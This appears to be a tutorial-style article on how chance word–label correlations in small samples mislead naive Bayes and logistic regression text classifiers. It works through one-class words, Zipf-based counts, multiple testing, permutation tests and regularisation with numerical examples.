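# Single-word shortcuts in bag-of-words text classifiers trained on small samples

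## Word counts, classifiers and shortcuts

Text classification sorts documents into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word of a vocabulary occurs in a document, ignores word order, and adds up one number per word, called the word's weight. A training algorithm sets these weights from a sample of documents that people have already labelled. When that sample is small, or when its collectors gathered the two classes in different ways, the algorithm can give large weights to words that have no bearing on what the label means, and a few such words can then decide predictions.

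### Counting and adding

O'Connor (2025), in *Text Classification*, a set of university lecture slides, counts the words of the sentence "i hate the actor i love the movie". Call it document A, and let document B be the shorter review "i love the movie". The counts are:

| | i | hate | love | the | movie | actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Document B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
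| Weight | 0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first two rows is a bag of words. The sentence "i love the actor i hate the movie" would have the same row as document A, although its writer holds the opposite opinion of the film.

A linear classifier turns a row of counts into a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the counts, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. A positive weight moves the score towards one class and a negative weight moves it towards the other. If the weights are those in the last row of the table and b is 0.4, document A scores −2.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 and document B scores 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. With the boundary at zero, A is classified as negative and B as positive. If the weight of *the* is then raised from 0 to 0.3, document A's score rises to 0.5 because it contains the word twice. Its label changes to positive, even though *the*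 expresses no opinion.

### Where the weights come from

Naive Bayes gets its weights by counting. For each class, it estimates how large a share of all the words in that class a given word makes up, and the weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

P(word | class) = (count of the word in the class + 1) / (all words in the class + vocabulary size)

weight = ln [ P(word | positive) / P(word | negative) ]

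The bias is the log ratio of the number of documents in the two classes. Without the added 1, known as smoothing, a word that never occurred in positive training documents would have probability zero in that class, and a single occurrence would override all other evidence. The classifier is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within a class, which is rarely true of real text.

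Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, work through a sample of five tiny film reviews. The three negative reviews contain 14 words in total and the two positive ones contain 9, with a joint vocabulary of 20. The test sentence is "predictable with no fun". *With* does not occur in the sample, so the classifier ignores it. *Predictable* and *no* each occur once, in negative reviews, and each get the weight ln [(1/29) / (2/34)] = −0.53. *Fun* occurs once, in a positive review, and gets +0.85. The bias is ln (2/3) = −0.41. The total is −0.62, so the classifier labels the sentence negative, which seems right.

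The textbook leaves the other words' weights as an exercise, and they are less sensible. The word *the* has the largest weight in the vocabulary, +1.26, because one of the positive reviews is "the most fun film of the summer" and no negative review contains *the*. The most negative weight is −0.94, for *and*, compared with −0.53 for *boring*. A common variant that counts each word at most once per document lowers the weight of *the* to +0.89 and changes that of *and* to −0.90, now the largest in magnitude. Deleting very common words, called stop words, would remove both, but not *summer*, which has the same weight as *fun* because the formula uses only word counts and theirs are identical.

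Logistic regression computes the same kind of score but fits all the weights together. It first converts the score into a probability:

P(positive | x) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the original weights, document A has a probability of 0.48 of being positive and document B 0.87. Training adjusts the weights and bias to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the true labels of the training documents. In practice, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the individual labels' probabilities. The weights and bias start at zero and change in small steps. After each document, every weight changes by a step size times (true label − predicted probability) × count, where the true label is 1 or 0.

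*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through one step of gradient descent with two features, the counts of positive and negative words in a review. The example is a positive review with 3 positive words and 2 negative ones, and the step size is 0.1. Both weights start at zero and the initial prediction is 0.5, so the step raises the weights to 0.15 and 0.10. After this one review, the classifier treats negative words as evidence that a review is positive. It takes more reviews, particularly negative ones, to bring that weight below zero.

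A one-class word is a word whose training occurrences all fall in a single class. If it occurs only in positive documents, the true label is always 1 and the predicted probability is always below 1, so every step raises the word's weight, and no finite weight maximises the likelihood. Jurafsky and Martin give this as the reason for regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The usual form, L2, subtracts α times the sum of the squared weights from the quantity to maximise, so a larger α means smaller weights. L1 subtracts α times the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Both penalties depend only on the size of the weights, so they shrink the weights of two words with identical counts alike, even if only one of the words is meaningful.

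Many classifiers replace raw counts with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It scales a count up for words found in few documents and down for words found in many. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, multiplies two factors for each word that occurs in a document:

tf = 1 + ln (count in the document)

idf = ln [ (1 + N) / (1 + df) ] + 1

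N is the number of training documents, and df, the document frequency, is the number that contain the word. In a sample of 1,000 documents, a word found in five of them has an idf of 6.1, and a word found in 900 has an idf of 1.1. Giving rare words more weight helps with classifying topics, where they tend to be informative, but it also magnifies the words most likely to appear in only one class by chance. A minimum document frequency limits this problem, and Verma drops every word that occurs in fewer than five documents. After the weighting, Verma rescales each document's values to a common length so that long documents do not get larger values just because they are long.

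### Measuring success

Because the weights are fitted to the training documents, performance on those documents is a poor guide to performance on new ones. The standard remedy is to set aside a random part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and score the classifier on the held-out part. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time and averages the results.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, misleads when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets of which 100 discuss a certain pie company. A program that answers "not about pie" every time is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them. F1 avoids this by combining precision, the share of documents labelled positive that really are positive, with recall, the share of real positives that the classifier finds:

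F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUC does not depend on a decision boundary. Google's *ROC and AUC* defines it as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two positive documents score 1.9 and 0.5, and two negative documents score 0.7 and −0.1. The positive document scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. With the boundary at zero, the classifier labels three documents positive, two of them correctly, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

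### Luck, artefacts and regularities that need not last

A word that says nothing about the meaning of a label can still predict it, and there are three quite different reasons why.

Some single-word shortcuts arise by chance. O'Connor points out that most words are rare, so any vocabulary has many words that appear in only a handful of training documents. Some of these will fall mostly or wholly in one class, as *summer* did. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list such sampling noise among the origins of misleading correlations and add that several hypotheses often fit limited data equally well. A chance association between a word and a class disappears in a larger sample.

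A dataset artefact comes from the way people collected or wrote the data, so adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, gives the hypothetical example of a collection of bird photographs in which only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. A real example occurs in medical recordings, where *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes it as fairly common for researchers to record healthy subjects in a different room from patients. One check is to try to predict the class from the silences alone. If the predictions beat guessing, the recording conditions reveal the class. In text datasets, the time of collection can also reveal the class. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) tested how well time information alone predicts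 the labels of misinformation datasets. It found extreme problems in two collections of tweets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, but in many of the other datasets time predicted the labels little better than guessing.

The remaining case is a real correlation that may not hold everywhere. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, and this pattern is not the result of faulty sampling. A classifier that relies on the background will still mislabel a landbird at a lake. Whether this counts as an error depends on the task, since someone sorting the pictures by habitat would want the classifier to use the background. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a correlation "spurious". Style is the equivalent in text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) separates traces of the process that produced a dataset from genuine differences between human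 and machine writing. It accepts differences in style as legitimate evidence, but warns that they can reverse from one setting to another.

A random held-out split reveals only patterns that arose by chance in the training set. Suppose *summer* happens to occur in four positive training reviews and no negative ones. In the held-out part it will appear about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so its weight will not help there and the score will drop. This drop is a sign of overfitting, though it does not identify the words responsible and may be hard to see if the held-out part is itself small. A random split does not reveal a shortcut like the photographer's signature, because signed pictures end up in both parts and the rule "signature means waterbird" works as well on the test pictures as on the training pictures. Cross-validation has the same limitation, because every part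 comes from the same collection.

Verma formally divides each document into c, the content that bears on whether it is true, and s, the marks of the publisher's style and formatting. If the collectors took the two classes from different publishers, s carries far more information about the label in the dataset than it does where people will use the classifier. A held-out split estimates the error rate on the dataset. Estimating the error rate in use requires different data or a different way of testing, and more documents or a more powerful model cannot substitute for these.

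That means testing on data from another source. But a second dataset exposes an artefact only if its makers did not repeat it, and a fragile regularity only if the regularity is weaker or absent there. Failure on outside data is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than success is evidence that there is none.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of shortcuts in general. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. The definition relies on a distinction between two kinds of test. In an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as they do when a dataset is split at random. In an o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test,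 the test data differ systematically from the training data.

Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in those pictures marked shape as the intended one.

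Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. A rule that works on the training data but fails an i.i.d. test uses overfitting features. A rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test uses shortcut features, and the intended rule passes both. By this standard, a word that predicts the label only by chance is an overfitting feature, not a shortcut, whereas a word that predicts it because of an artefact or a fragile regularity is a shortcut. A word's weight can also reflect both chance and a real tendency. For example, a word that occurs slightly more often in one class may, in a small sample, occur only in that class. This inflates its weight, which more data would reduce but not eliminate.

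Collecting more data helps when a word matches a label by chance, but Geirhos and colleagues note that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. A more capable model does not remove them either. BERT, a neural language model far more powerful than any word-count classifier, could beat guessing on a dataset of arguments by detecting the single word "not".

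### Why word counts remain in use

Word-count classifiers still serve as baselines, partly because they are hard to beat. *M-DAIGT* (2025), a shared task on detecting machine-generated text, compared them with ARBERTv2, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) pretrained on Arabic text. On news articles, logistic regression over words and word pairs reached an F1 of about 0.98 and ARBERTv2 about 0.97. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports an average score across categories of 0.868 for logistic regression and 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer on validation data. On text from another source, the scores were 0.462 and 0.496. Both scores fell by nearly half, a much larger difference than the gap between the models.

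*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared TF-IDF with a method that reads the internal states of language models. For sentiment, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.83 and the other method had 0.97. The paper explains that sentiment depends on combinations such as "not bad", which a bag of words splits into separate words.

That weakness makes the model useful for auditing datasets. If a model that cannot represent word order nearly solves a task that should require understanding, there is reason to suspect the dataset. *Forgotten Words* (2026) uses a TF-IDF baseline this way for dementia detection in speech, where a strong result means that vocabulary alone is enough to identify the class. Verma chooses a linear model because it has one readable weight per word, gives the same result on every run, and is too simple for anyone to attribute a high score to sophisticated inference.

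A high score doesn't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, because words can also be good evidence, as *goalkeeper* is for an article about sport. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* examined two collections of abstracts in which formatting alone separated human from machine text barely better than chance (AUC 0.52 to 0.55), while TF-IDF separated them almost perfectly (0.99 or more). The paper attributes the TF-IDF result to a difference in average word length that cleaning the text cannot remove. An auditor can find which words matter in a given dataset by ranking them by weight, reading the top of the list, deleting those words, retraining, and measuring how far the score falls. A large drop means the classifier relied heavily on a few words, and little or no drop means the signal is spread across the vocabulary.

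## Random labels: how many words match a class by chance

Suppose we shuffle 40 documents and label the first 20 A and the other 20 B. No word is informative about these random labels, but many words will still occur in only one class. The number of such words gives a baseline for real samples of this size, in which most words are probably just as uninformative.

### Counting one-class words

Take a word that occurs in k of the 40 documents. There are C(40,k) ways to choose k documents from 40, and C(20,k) of them contain only A documents. Another C(20,k) contain only B documents. Random labelling makes all these choices equally likely, so

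P(one-class word) = 2 · C(20,k) / C(40,k)

For k = 3, the probability is 2 × 1,140 / 9,880, or about 0.23. Going through the documents one at a time gives the same answer. The second document has the same label as the first with probability 19/39. If it does, the third also matches with probability 18/38, and the product is about 0.23.

| Documents containing the word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
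|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one-class word | 1 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

If 600 words occur in exactly three documents and 250 in exactly five, the expected number of one-class words is 600 × 0.231 ≈ 138 in the three-document group and 250 × 0.047 ≈ 12 in the five-document group. These averages hold even if the words tend to occur together, because expected values add whether or not the words are independent. Co-occurrence can, however, make the count vary more from one shuffle to the next. For example, if ten names all appear in the same three documents, either all ten are one-class words or none is.

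The average document contains about 12 of these 150 words, and every one of them points to the document's own label.

With 4,000 documents, half in each class, a word found in three of them is still a one-class word with probability 0.25. However, a word that occurs in 3 of 40 documents would occur in roughly 300 of 4,000, and 300 random labels will practically never all be the same. The one-class words that remain in the larger sample are therefore much rarer, and each affects 0.075% of the documents instead of 7.5%.

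### Why there are so many rare words

The calculation produces large numbers only because so many words are rare. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one.

Davis (2019), in *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes*, restates the law for rare words. In his idealised text with V distinct words, the word of rank r occurs V/r times, rounded down. A word therefore occurs at least n times if its rank is no greater than V/n, which means that V/n words do so. Subtracting the words that occur at least n + 1 times leaves

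V/n − V/(n+1) = V / (n(n+1))

words that occur exactly n times. Half the vocabulary occurs once, a sixth twice, a twelfth three times, a twentieth four times and a thirtieth five times. A vocabulary of 7,200 words would have 600 that occur three times and 240 that occur five times, close to the constructed sample. Davis counts occurrences, though, and the one-class calculation needs documents. Since words often repeat within a document, some of those 600 would be in only one or two documents, where a one-class word is even more likely.

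Real text fits these proportions only at a certain sample size, which varies by text. Below that size, rare words make up a larger share. In Davis's figures for the King James Bible, a sample of 4,042 running words has 993 distinct words, and 64% of them occur once. In the full text of about a million words, 32% do. In William Blake's *Poems*, with 8,354 running words, 55% of the distinct words occur once. *Application of a Quantum Ensemble Model to Linguistic Analysis* (2010) gives a usual range of 40 to 60% for large text samples and notes that the share falls slightly with length. As a text gets longer, it repeats words that had occurred only once and adds new words too slowly to keep the share up.

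If document frequencies followed Davis's proportions and labels were random, about 780 words in a 7,200-word vocabulary would occur in two or more documents, all from the same class. A minimum document frequency of five, as used in Verma's fake-news audit, would reduce that to about 16. It would also remove four fifths of the vocabulary, including any informative rare words.

### Words that merely lean towards a class

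A word does not have to be confined to one class to mislead a classifier. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, estimate how many uninformative words will lean towards a class by more than a chosen amount. They assume that each of D documents is equally likely to belong to either class and that its words are independent draws. There are V uninformative words, each equally probable in both classes, with a probability of at most p. A word is "spurious" if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold γ. Their Proposition 1 gives the expected number of spurious words as

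V · [1 − Φ(γ/σ)], where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The number grows in proportion to the vocabulary. It shrinks as documents accumulate, because σ falls, and it is larger for rare words, because their σ is higher.

The proof shows only that the expected number is at least this large, which is a weaker claim than the proposition. The bound is also loose. For two classes of equal size, the variance formula in the proof gives (4/D)(1/p − 1), which doubles σ. In addition, the bound counts only words associated with one particular class.

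For the 600 three-document words, p, the share of documents that contain the word, is 3/40. With γ set to 1, a word is spurious if it is more than 2.7 times as frequent in B as in A. The proposition gives 22 such words, while using the variance from the proof gives about 110. The exact expectation is 69, because a three-document word exceeds the threshold only if all three documents are in B, which is the case for half of the 138 one-class words. The normal approximation is poor when the counts are this small.

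Kuleshov and colleagues use the proposition to explain why swapping synonyms can fool a classifier. If "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews and "certainly" does not, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" raises a review's score without changing its meaning. On a spam corpus, substitutions selected to cause errors cut the accuracy of naive Bayes from 97.1% to 15.1%, while its accuracy after random changes was 97.7%. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that synonyms can also differ for reasons other than chance, such as second meanings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of chance in sampling.

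### Fitting any labels perfectly

With enough words, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of its training documents. The simplest case is a sample in which every document contains a word that no other document has. The classifier labels every training document correctly if it gives one such word from each document a weight of +1 for label A or −1 for label B, and gives all other words a weight of zero. In the 7,200-word vocabulary, 3,600 words occur only once, an average of 90 per document.

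Word weights can sometimes produce every target score even when a document has no word of its own. For example, suppose the documents "good film", "good plot" and "dull plot" have target scores of +1, −1 and +1. Both words in "good plot" also occur in the other documents, but weights of −2 for *good*, +3 for *film*, +1 for *plot* and 0 for *dull* produce all three scores.

The general condition comes from linear algebra. Put the counts in a table X with one row per document and one column per word, and put the target scores in a list y. A perfect fit is a set of weights w that satisfies

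Xw = y

Columns are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each column has 40 entries, so at most 40 columns can be independent, however large the vocabulary. If the table contains 40 independent columns, we can set all other weights to zero and find theirs by solving 40 equations in 40 unknowns. These equations have a solution for every y, including each of the roughly 138 billion ways to divide 40 documents into two classes of 20. A vocabulary of several thousand words will usually provide 40 independent columns. It won't if, for example, two documents have identical word counts, because they then get the same score whatever the weights.

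Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the words are related to the labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found that neural networks for image classification also easily fitted random labels, even when random noise replaced the images. Explicit regularisation made no qualitative difference. Perfect training accuracy is not evidence against a classifier either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that, puzzlingly, networks able to fit random labels also generalise well when the labels are real.

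Genetics researchers met this problem early because their studies often have few patients and thousands of measurements for each. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation in which each dataset had 20 random profiles of 6,000 values, ten arbitrarily labelled class 1 and ten class 2. In 98.2% of the datasets, the classifier made no errors on its own training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one profile at a time, still showed no errors in 90.2% of the datasets when the researchers first selected the most class-related genes using all 20 profiles. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round, the median was 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would give.

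The same mistake is easy to make with text. Someone who picks the most class-specific words from all 40 documents and then cross-validates only the weights has already used the held-out labels.

Even in the correct version, individual datasets had anywhere from 0 to 20 errors, so one good cross-validation score from a very small sample can be luck. Researchers have disagreed about whether small samples also inflate such scores on average. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* discusses work by Combrisson and Jerbi, who found above-chance accuracy on small samples of pure noise and concluded that small samples approximate randomness badly. In the paper's own simulations, accuracy stayed at chance level for every sample size with either a separate test set or nested cross-validation, which chooses model settings using only the training data. Accuracy was inflated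 only when the validation method pooled training and test data.

A classifier needs few features to fit noise. Wang, Do and colleagues simulated 60 samples with 6,200 random variables in *Merging microarray data, robust feature selection, and predicting prognosis in prostate cancer* (2007). They added variables to a linear classifier one at a time, and between 8 and 11 were enough for perfect classification. On real tumours, a seven-gene logistic regression model also classified every training case correctly. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, it misclassified 19 of 62, the same number as labelling every tumour low-grade would have.

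### The strongest chance correlation

So few variables suffice because the search can choose from thousands. How well the best single variable does by luck is a question about correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for unrelated variables in an unlimited sample. In a sample of n documents, the correlation between two unrelated variables varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.16 for 40 documents. The largest of p independent standard normal values is around √(2 ln p). Multiplying the two gives a rough guide:

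largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

With 5,000 features and 40 documents, the largest correlation expected by chance between any feature and random labels is about 0.65. Ten times as many features would raise it only to 0.74, whereas four times as many documents would halve it.

Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, demonstrate the effect by simulation. They generated 60 observations of either 800 or 6,400 independent normal variables, recorded the largest absolute correlation between the first variable and any other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The maximum was higher with more variables. A formula that remains accurate when n is small, from Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, gives a median maximum of about 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400. The rough guide gives 0.47 and 0.54.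 Fan, Han and Liu also looked for the combination of four unrelated variables that best matched the first. When there were 6,400 variables, they describe the first as "practically indistinguishable" from that combination.

For 40 documents and 5,000 features, Gong and colleagues' formula gives a median of about 0.57, so the guide is somewhat high even for normal variables. It is less accurate still for word counts. If a one-class word occurs in k of the 40 documents, the correlation between its presence and the label is √(k/(40 − k)), which is 0.28 for three documents, 0.38 for five and 0.50 for eight. A word must occur in at least 12 documents to reach 0.65, and only one word in 12 occurs that often in Davis's idealised vocabulary. The effective number of candidates is therefore far below 5,000, and it falls further because words that tend to appear together do not provide independent chances.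 Correlation also understates how much the rarest one-class words can affect a classifier, which can give them large weights.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, extend the theory from one feature to the best combination of s features out of p, and allow the features to be correlated. Their method keeps the real table of features, replaces the response with random numbers and finds the best fit, then repeats this to get the distribution of fits that chance alone can produce. They apply it to data on 90 people, using 47,292 gene measurements to predict the activity of another gene. A standard selection method picked 25 measurements, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. With random responses, the best fit using 25 measurements had a median correlation of 0.995. Only models with three or fewer measurements beat the 90th percentile of the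 chance distribution.

A real result can fall below the chance median because the benchmark is the best of all possible sets of 25, and the selection method does not search for that set. According to the paper, a fit can fall short of the benchmark even when another test shows that the features as a whole are related to the response.

Labels such as A and B need a different measure of fit. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) provides one for logistic regression. Its data cover 246 cancer patients and 10,707 genes, and the label is whether the patient survived three years without a relapse or similar event. Ten-fold cross-validation chose a model with 40 genes, which fitted no better than the best fit 40 genes could achieve by chance. The largest model that fitted better than chance had 17 genes. Cross-validation chooses the model that predicts best,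 which does not guarantee that each gene belongs in the model.

### Testing thousands of words at once

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real association. Researchers often treat p-values below 0.05 as significant. A one-class word found in five documents has a p-value of 0.047, so it meets that standard, yet the constructed sample has about 12 such words by chance alone. Testing 5,000 words unrelated to the class at the 0.05 level can produce up to 250 false positives on average. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

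The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 5,000 words, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001. The probability that at least one unrelated word passes is then no more than 5,000 × 0.00001 = 0.05, even if some words tend to occur together.

With 40 documents, the corrected threshold is very hard to meet. A word found in 13 documents, all of one class, has a p-value of 0.000013 and fails. It takes 14 documents to pass, and in Davis's idealised vocabulary only one word in 14 occurs that often. Suppose *goalkeeper* appears in 8 of 20 articles about sport and in none of 20 others. Its p-value is 0.003, so it fails, although it is an excellent clue. Failing the correction therefore doesn't show whether a word is meaningful or matches its class by chance.

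Testing fewer words helps a little, as long as they are chosen without using the labels. With only the 500 most common words, the threshold is 0.0001, and a word found in only one class must appear in at least 12 documents to pass. In their review of big data, Fan and colleagues say that guarding against even one false discovery is no longer suitable when researchers test thousands of genes. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. This suits an auditor who wants a list of words to inspect and can tolerate some mistakes.

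### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test replaces the formulas with repeated shuffling. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) sets out the procedure for classifiers. The researcher computes a score with the true labels, shuffles the labels many times, and recomputes the score after each shuffle. The shuffled scores show what to expect if the text and the labels are independent. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the p-value for m random shuffles as

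p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where b is the number of shuffles that score higher than the true labels. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The score can be the number of one-class words. Shuffling the labels leaves the documents intact, so the test accounts for rare words and for words that occur together, and it needs no normal approximation. If the true labels produce more one-class words than nearly all the shuffles, some words are probably related to the label, though the test does not identify them. To test individual words, a researcher can record the largest correlation in each shuffle, as Gong and colleagues do for arbitrarily correlated features. A word whose correlation with the true labels exceeds 95% of these maxima passes a test that already accounts for vocabulary size. Rare words still cannot pass it, for the same reason they fail the Bonferroni correction.

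Training accuracy is useless as a score here, because the classifier can reach 100% under every shuffle. Held-out accuracy works, but with only 40 documents the test set is small. If half of them are used for testing, a classifier that guesses gets at least 14 of 20 right with probability 0.058 and at least 15 with probability 0.021. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires 75% accuracy, which a classifier only modestly better than chance will often fail to reach.

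*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two ways to shuffle the labels. One keeps the trained classifier fixed and tests whether that particular classifier beats chance. The other retrains after every shuffle and tests whether any classifier can learn to beat chance from such data.

The test loses more power when documents come in groups. If the 40 documents come from eight authors, four in each class, the researcher should keep the same label on all of an author's documents when shuffling, which allows only 70 labellings. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which shuffles group labels to check near-perfect classifiers, notes that the p-value cannot fall below one divided by the number of possible labellings. Here that minimum is 0.014, however many documents each author wrote.

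The same paper takes a small p-value as a sign that the classifier has found a generalisable signal. That inference is safe only for new documents from the same source. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between words and labels, including any the collectors created by accident, such as a publisher's name that appears in all the documents of one class, so such an artefact passes a permutation test as easily as a meaningful word does.

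## A weak real signal: how chance words outweigh it

Suppose the 40 documents from the random-label example, 20 in class A and 20 in class B, also contain a few words that do carry information about the class. Each occurs in 12 A documents and 6 B documents, matching its true rates of 60% in class A and 30% in class B. This signal is real but weak, and the classifier has to weigh it against the words that match the labels by chance in any sample of this size.

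### One chance word against two informative ones

To keep the arithmetic short, let naive Bayes count documents instead of occurrences and score only the words present in a document. The classes are the same size, so the bias is zero and a word's weight reduces to

weight = ln [ (A documents with the word + 1) / (B documents with the word + 1) ]

An informative word gets a weight of ln (13/7) = 0.62. A chance word found in five documents of A and none of B gets ln 6 = 1.79, or −1.79 if the classes are reversed.

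A new document that contains two informative words and one chance word from B scores 0.62 + 0.62 − 1.79 = −0.55, so the classifier assigns it to B with a probability of 0.63. But each informative word is twice as common in A, and the chance word is not evidence for either class. If words are independent, as naive Bayes assumes, the true odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. A third informative word would raise the score to only +0.07, just enough to assign the document to A.

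Even rarer words can do this:

| Documents containing the word (A, B) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 12, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 0.62 |

A word from a single training document outweighs an informative word, and a one-class word from three documents outweighs two of them.

Chance words pull in both directions and partly cancel, but there are so many that they can still outweigh a weak real signal. If the vocabulary has ten informative words, a classifier that uses only these and answers A when at least five are present is right 84% of the time. Adding the roughly 150 one-class words that random labelling produced among words that appear in three or five documents, each with its naive Bayes weight, lowers accuracy to about 58%, even with the boundary in the best place. The rest of the rare vocabulary would lower it further.

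With 4,000 documents in the same proportions, an informative word gets a weight of ln (1,201/601) = 0.69. A chance word as frequent as before occurs in 500 documents, split almost evenly between the classes. An ordinary split of 262 to 238 gives ln (263/239) = 0.10. The new document scores 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.10 = 1.28 and is classified as A. The larger sample also has words that occur in only five documents, all of one class, and get weights of 1.79, but each appears in only about one new document in 800.

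Testing each word separately gives the same ranking as naive Bayes in the small sample, with the chance word ahead. An uninformative word that appears in five documents has a 0.047 probability of being a one-class word, while one that appears in 18 documents has a 0.11 probability of splitting 12 to 6 or more unevenly. The chance word's evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests because hundreds of other words had the same opportunity, but that can't be seen from its own counts.

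### Weights without limit

Logistic regression can go further wrong than naive Bayes. For a model with one word, Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!*, give a formula for the weight that maximises the likelihood. In terms of documents it is

weight = ln [ (A with the word × B without it) / (B with the word × A without it) ]

For the informative word this is ln [(12 × 14) / (6 × 8)] = 1.25. For the chance word the denominator is zero, because no B document contains it, and the weight is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* restates the general condition found by Albert and Anderson, that finite estimates exist only if no weighted sum of the features divides the two classes. With 40 documents and thousands of words, some weighted sum nearly always divides them.

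Software still prints finite numbers because it stops after a certain number of steps. According to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, the values depend on each program's stopping rule. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* calls them "rather arbitrary" and adds that separation can go unnoticed. The size of a one-class word's weight in an unpenalised model may therefore depend more on the software than on the word.

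Firth's correction, a mild penalty, keeps the estimates finite. In the one-word case, it is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. The chance word then gets a weight of 2.68 and the informative word 1.19, so the chance word still outweighs two informative words combined.

An alternative is to collect more data until the separation disappears. Šinkovec and colleagues simulated this in 72 scenarios with 2 to 10 variables and 80 to 500 observations. In some scenarios the sample had to grow to almost 12 times its original size on average. After accounting for the extra observations, they found Firth's correction on the original data more efficient in all but four scenarios, though it did badly in some of the smallest samples. In one of their real examples, none of the first 17 seed-eating birds had parasites, but 2 of 30 did after the researchers enlarged the sample. Collecting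 more data suits a study with a few fixed variables, but new documents bring new rare words, so a growing text sample may never stop being separable.

### What L2, L1 and TF-IDF do to the two kinds of word

Regularisation also stops the growth, and if it is strong enough it changes which word wins. Under a strong L2 penalty all weights stay near zero and all predicted probabilities stay near 0.5. The solution is then approximately

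weight ≈ (A documents with the word − B documents with the word) / (4α)

The informative word's weight is proportional to 12 − 6 = 6, and the chance word's weight is proportional to 5 − 0 = 5. Two informative words together now outweigh one chance word by 12 to 5.

A strong penalty makes common words a problem, because chance produces its largest differences in raw counts among them. An uninformative word in 18 documents has an 11% chance of a difference of at least six, and a word with that large a difference gets as much weight as an informative one. The penalty therefore replaces many rare chance words with fewer common ones, which is probably an improvement but doesn't solve the problem.

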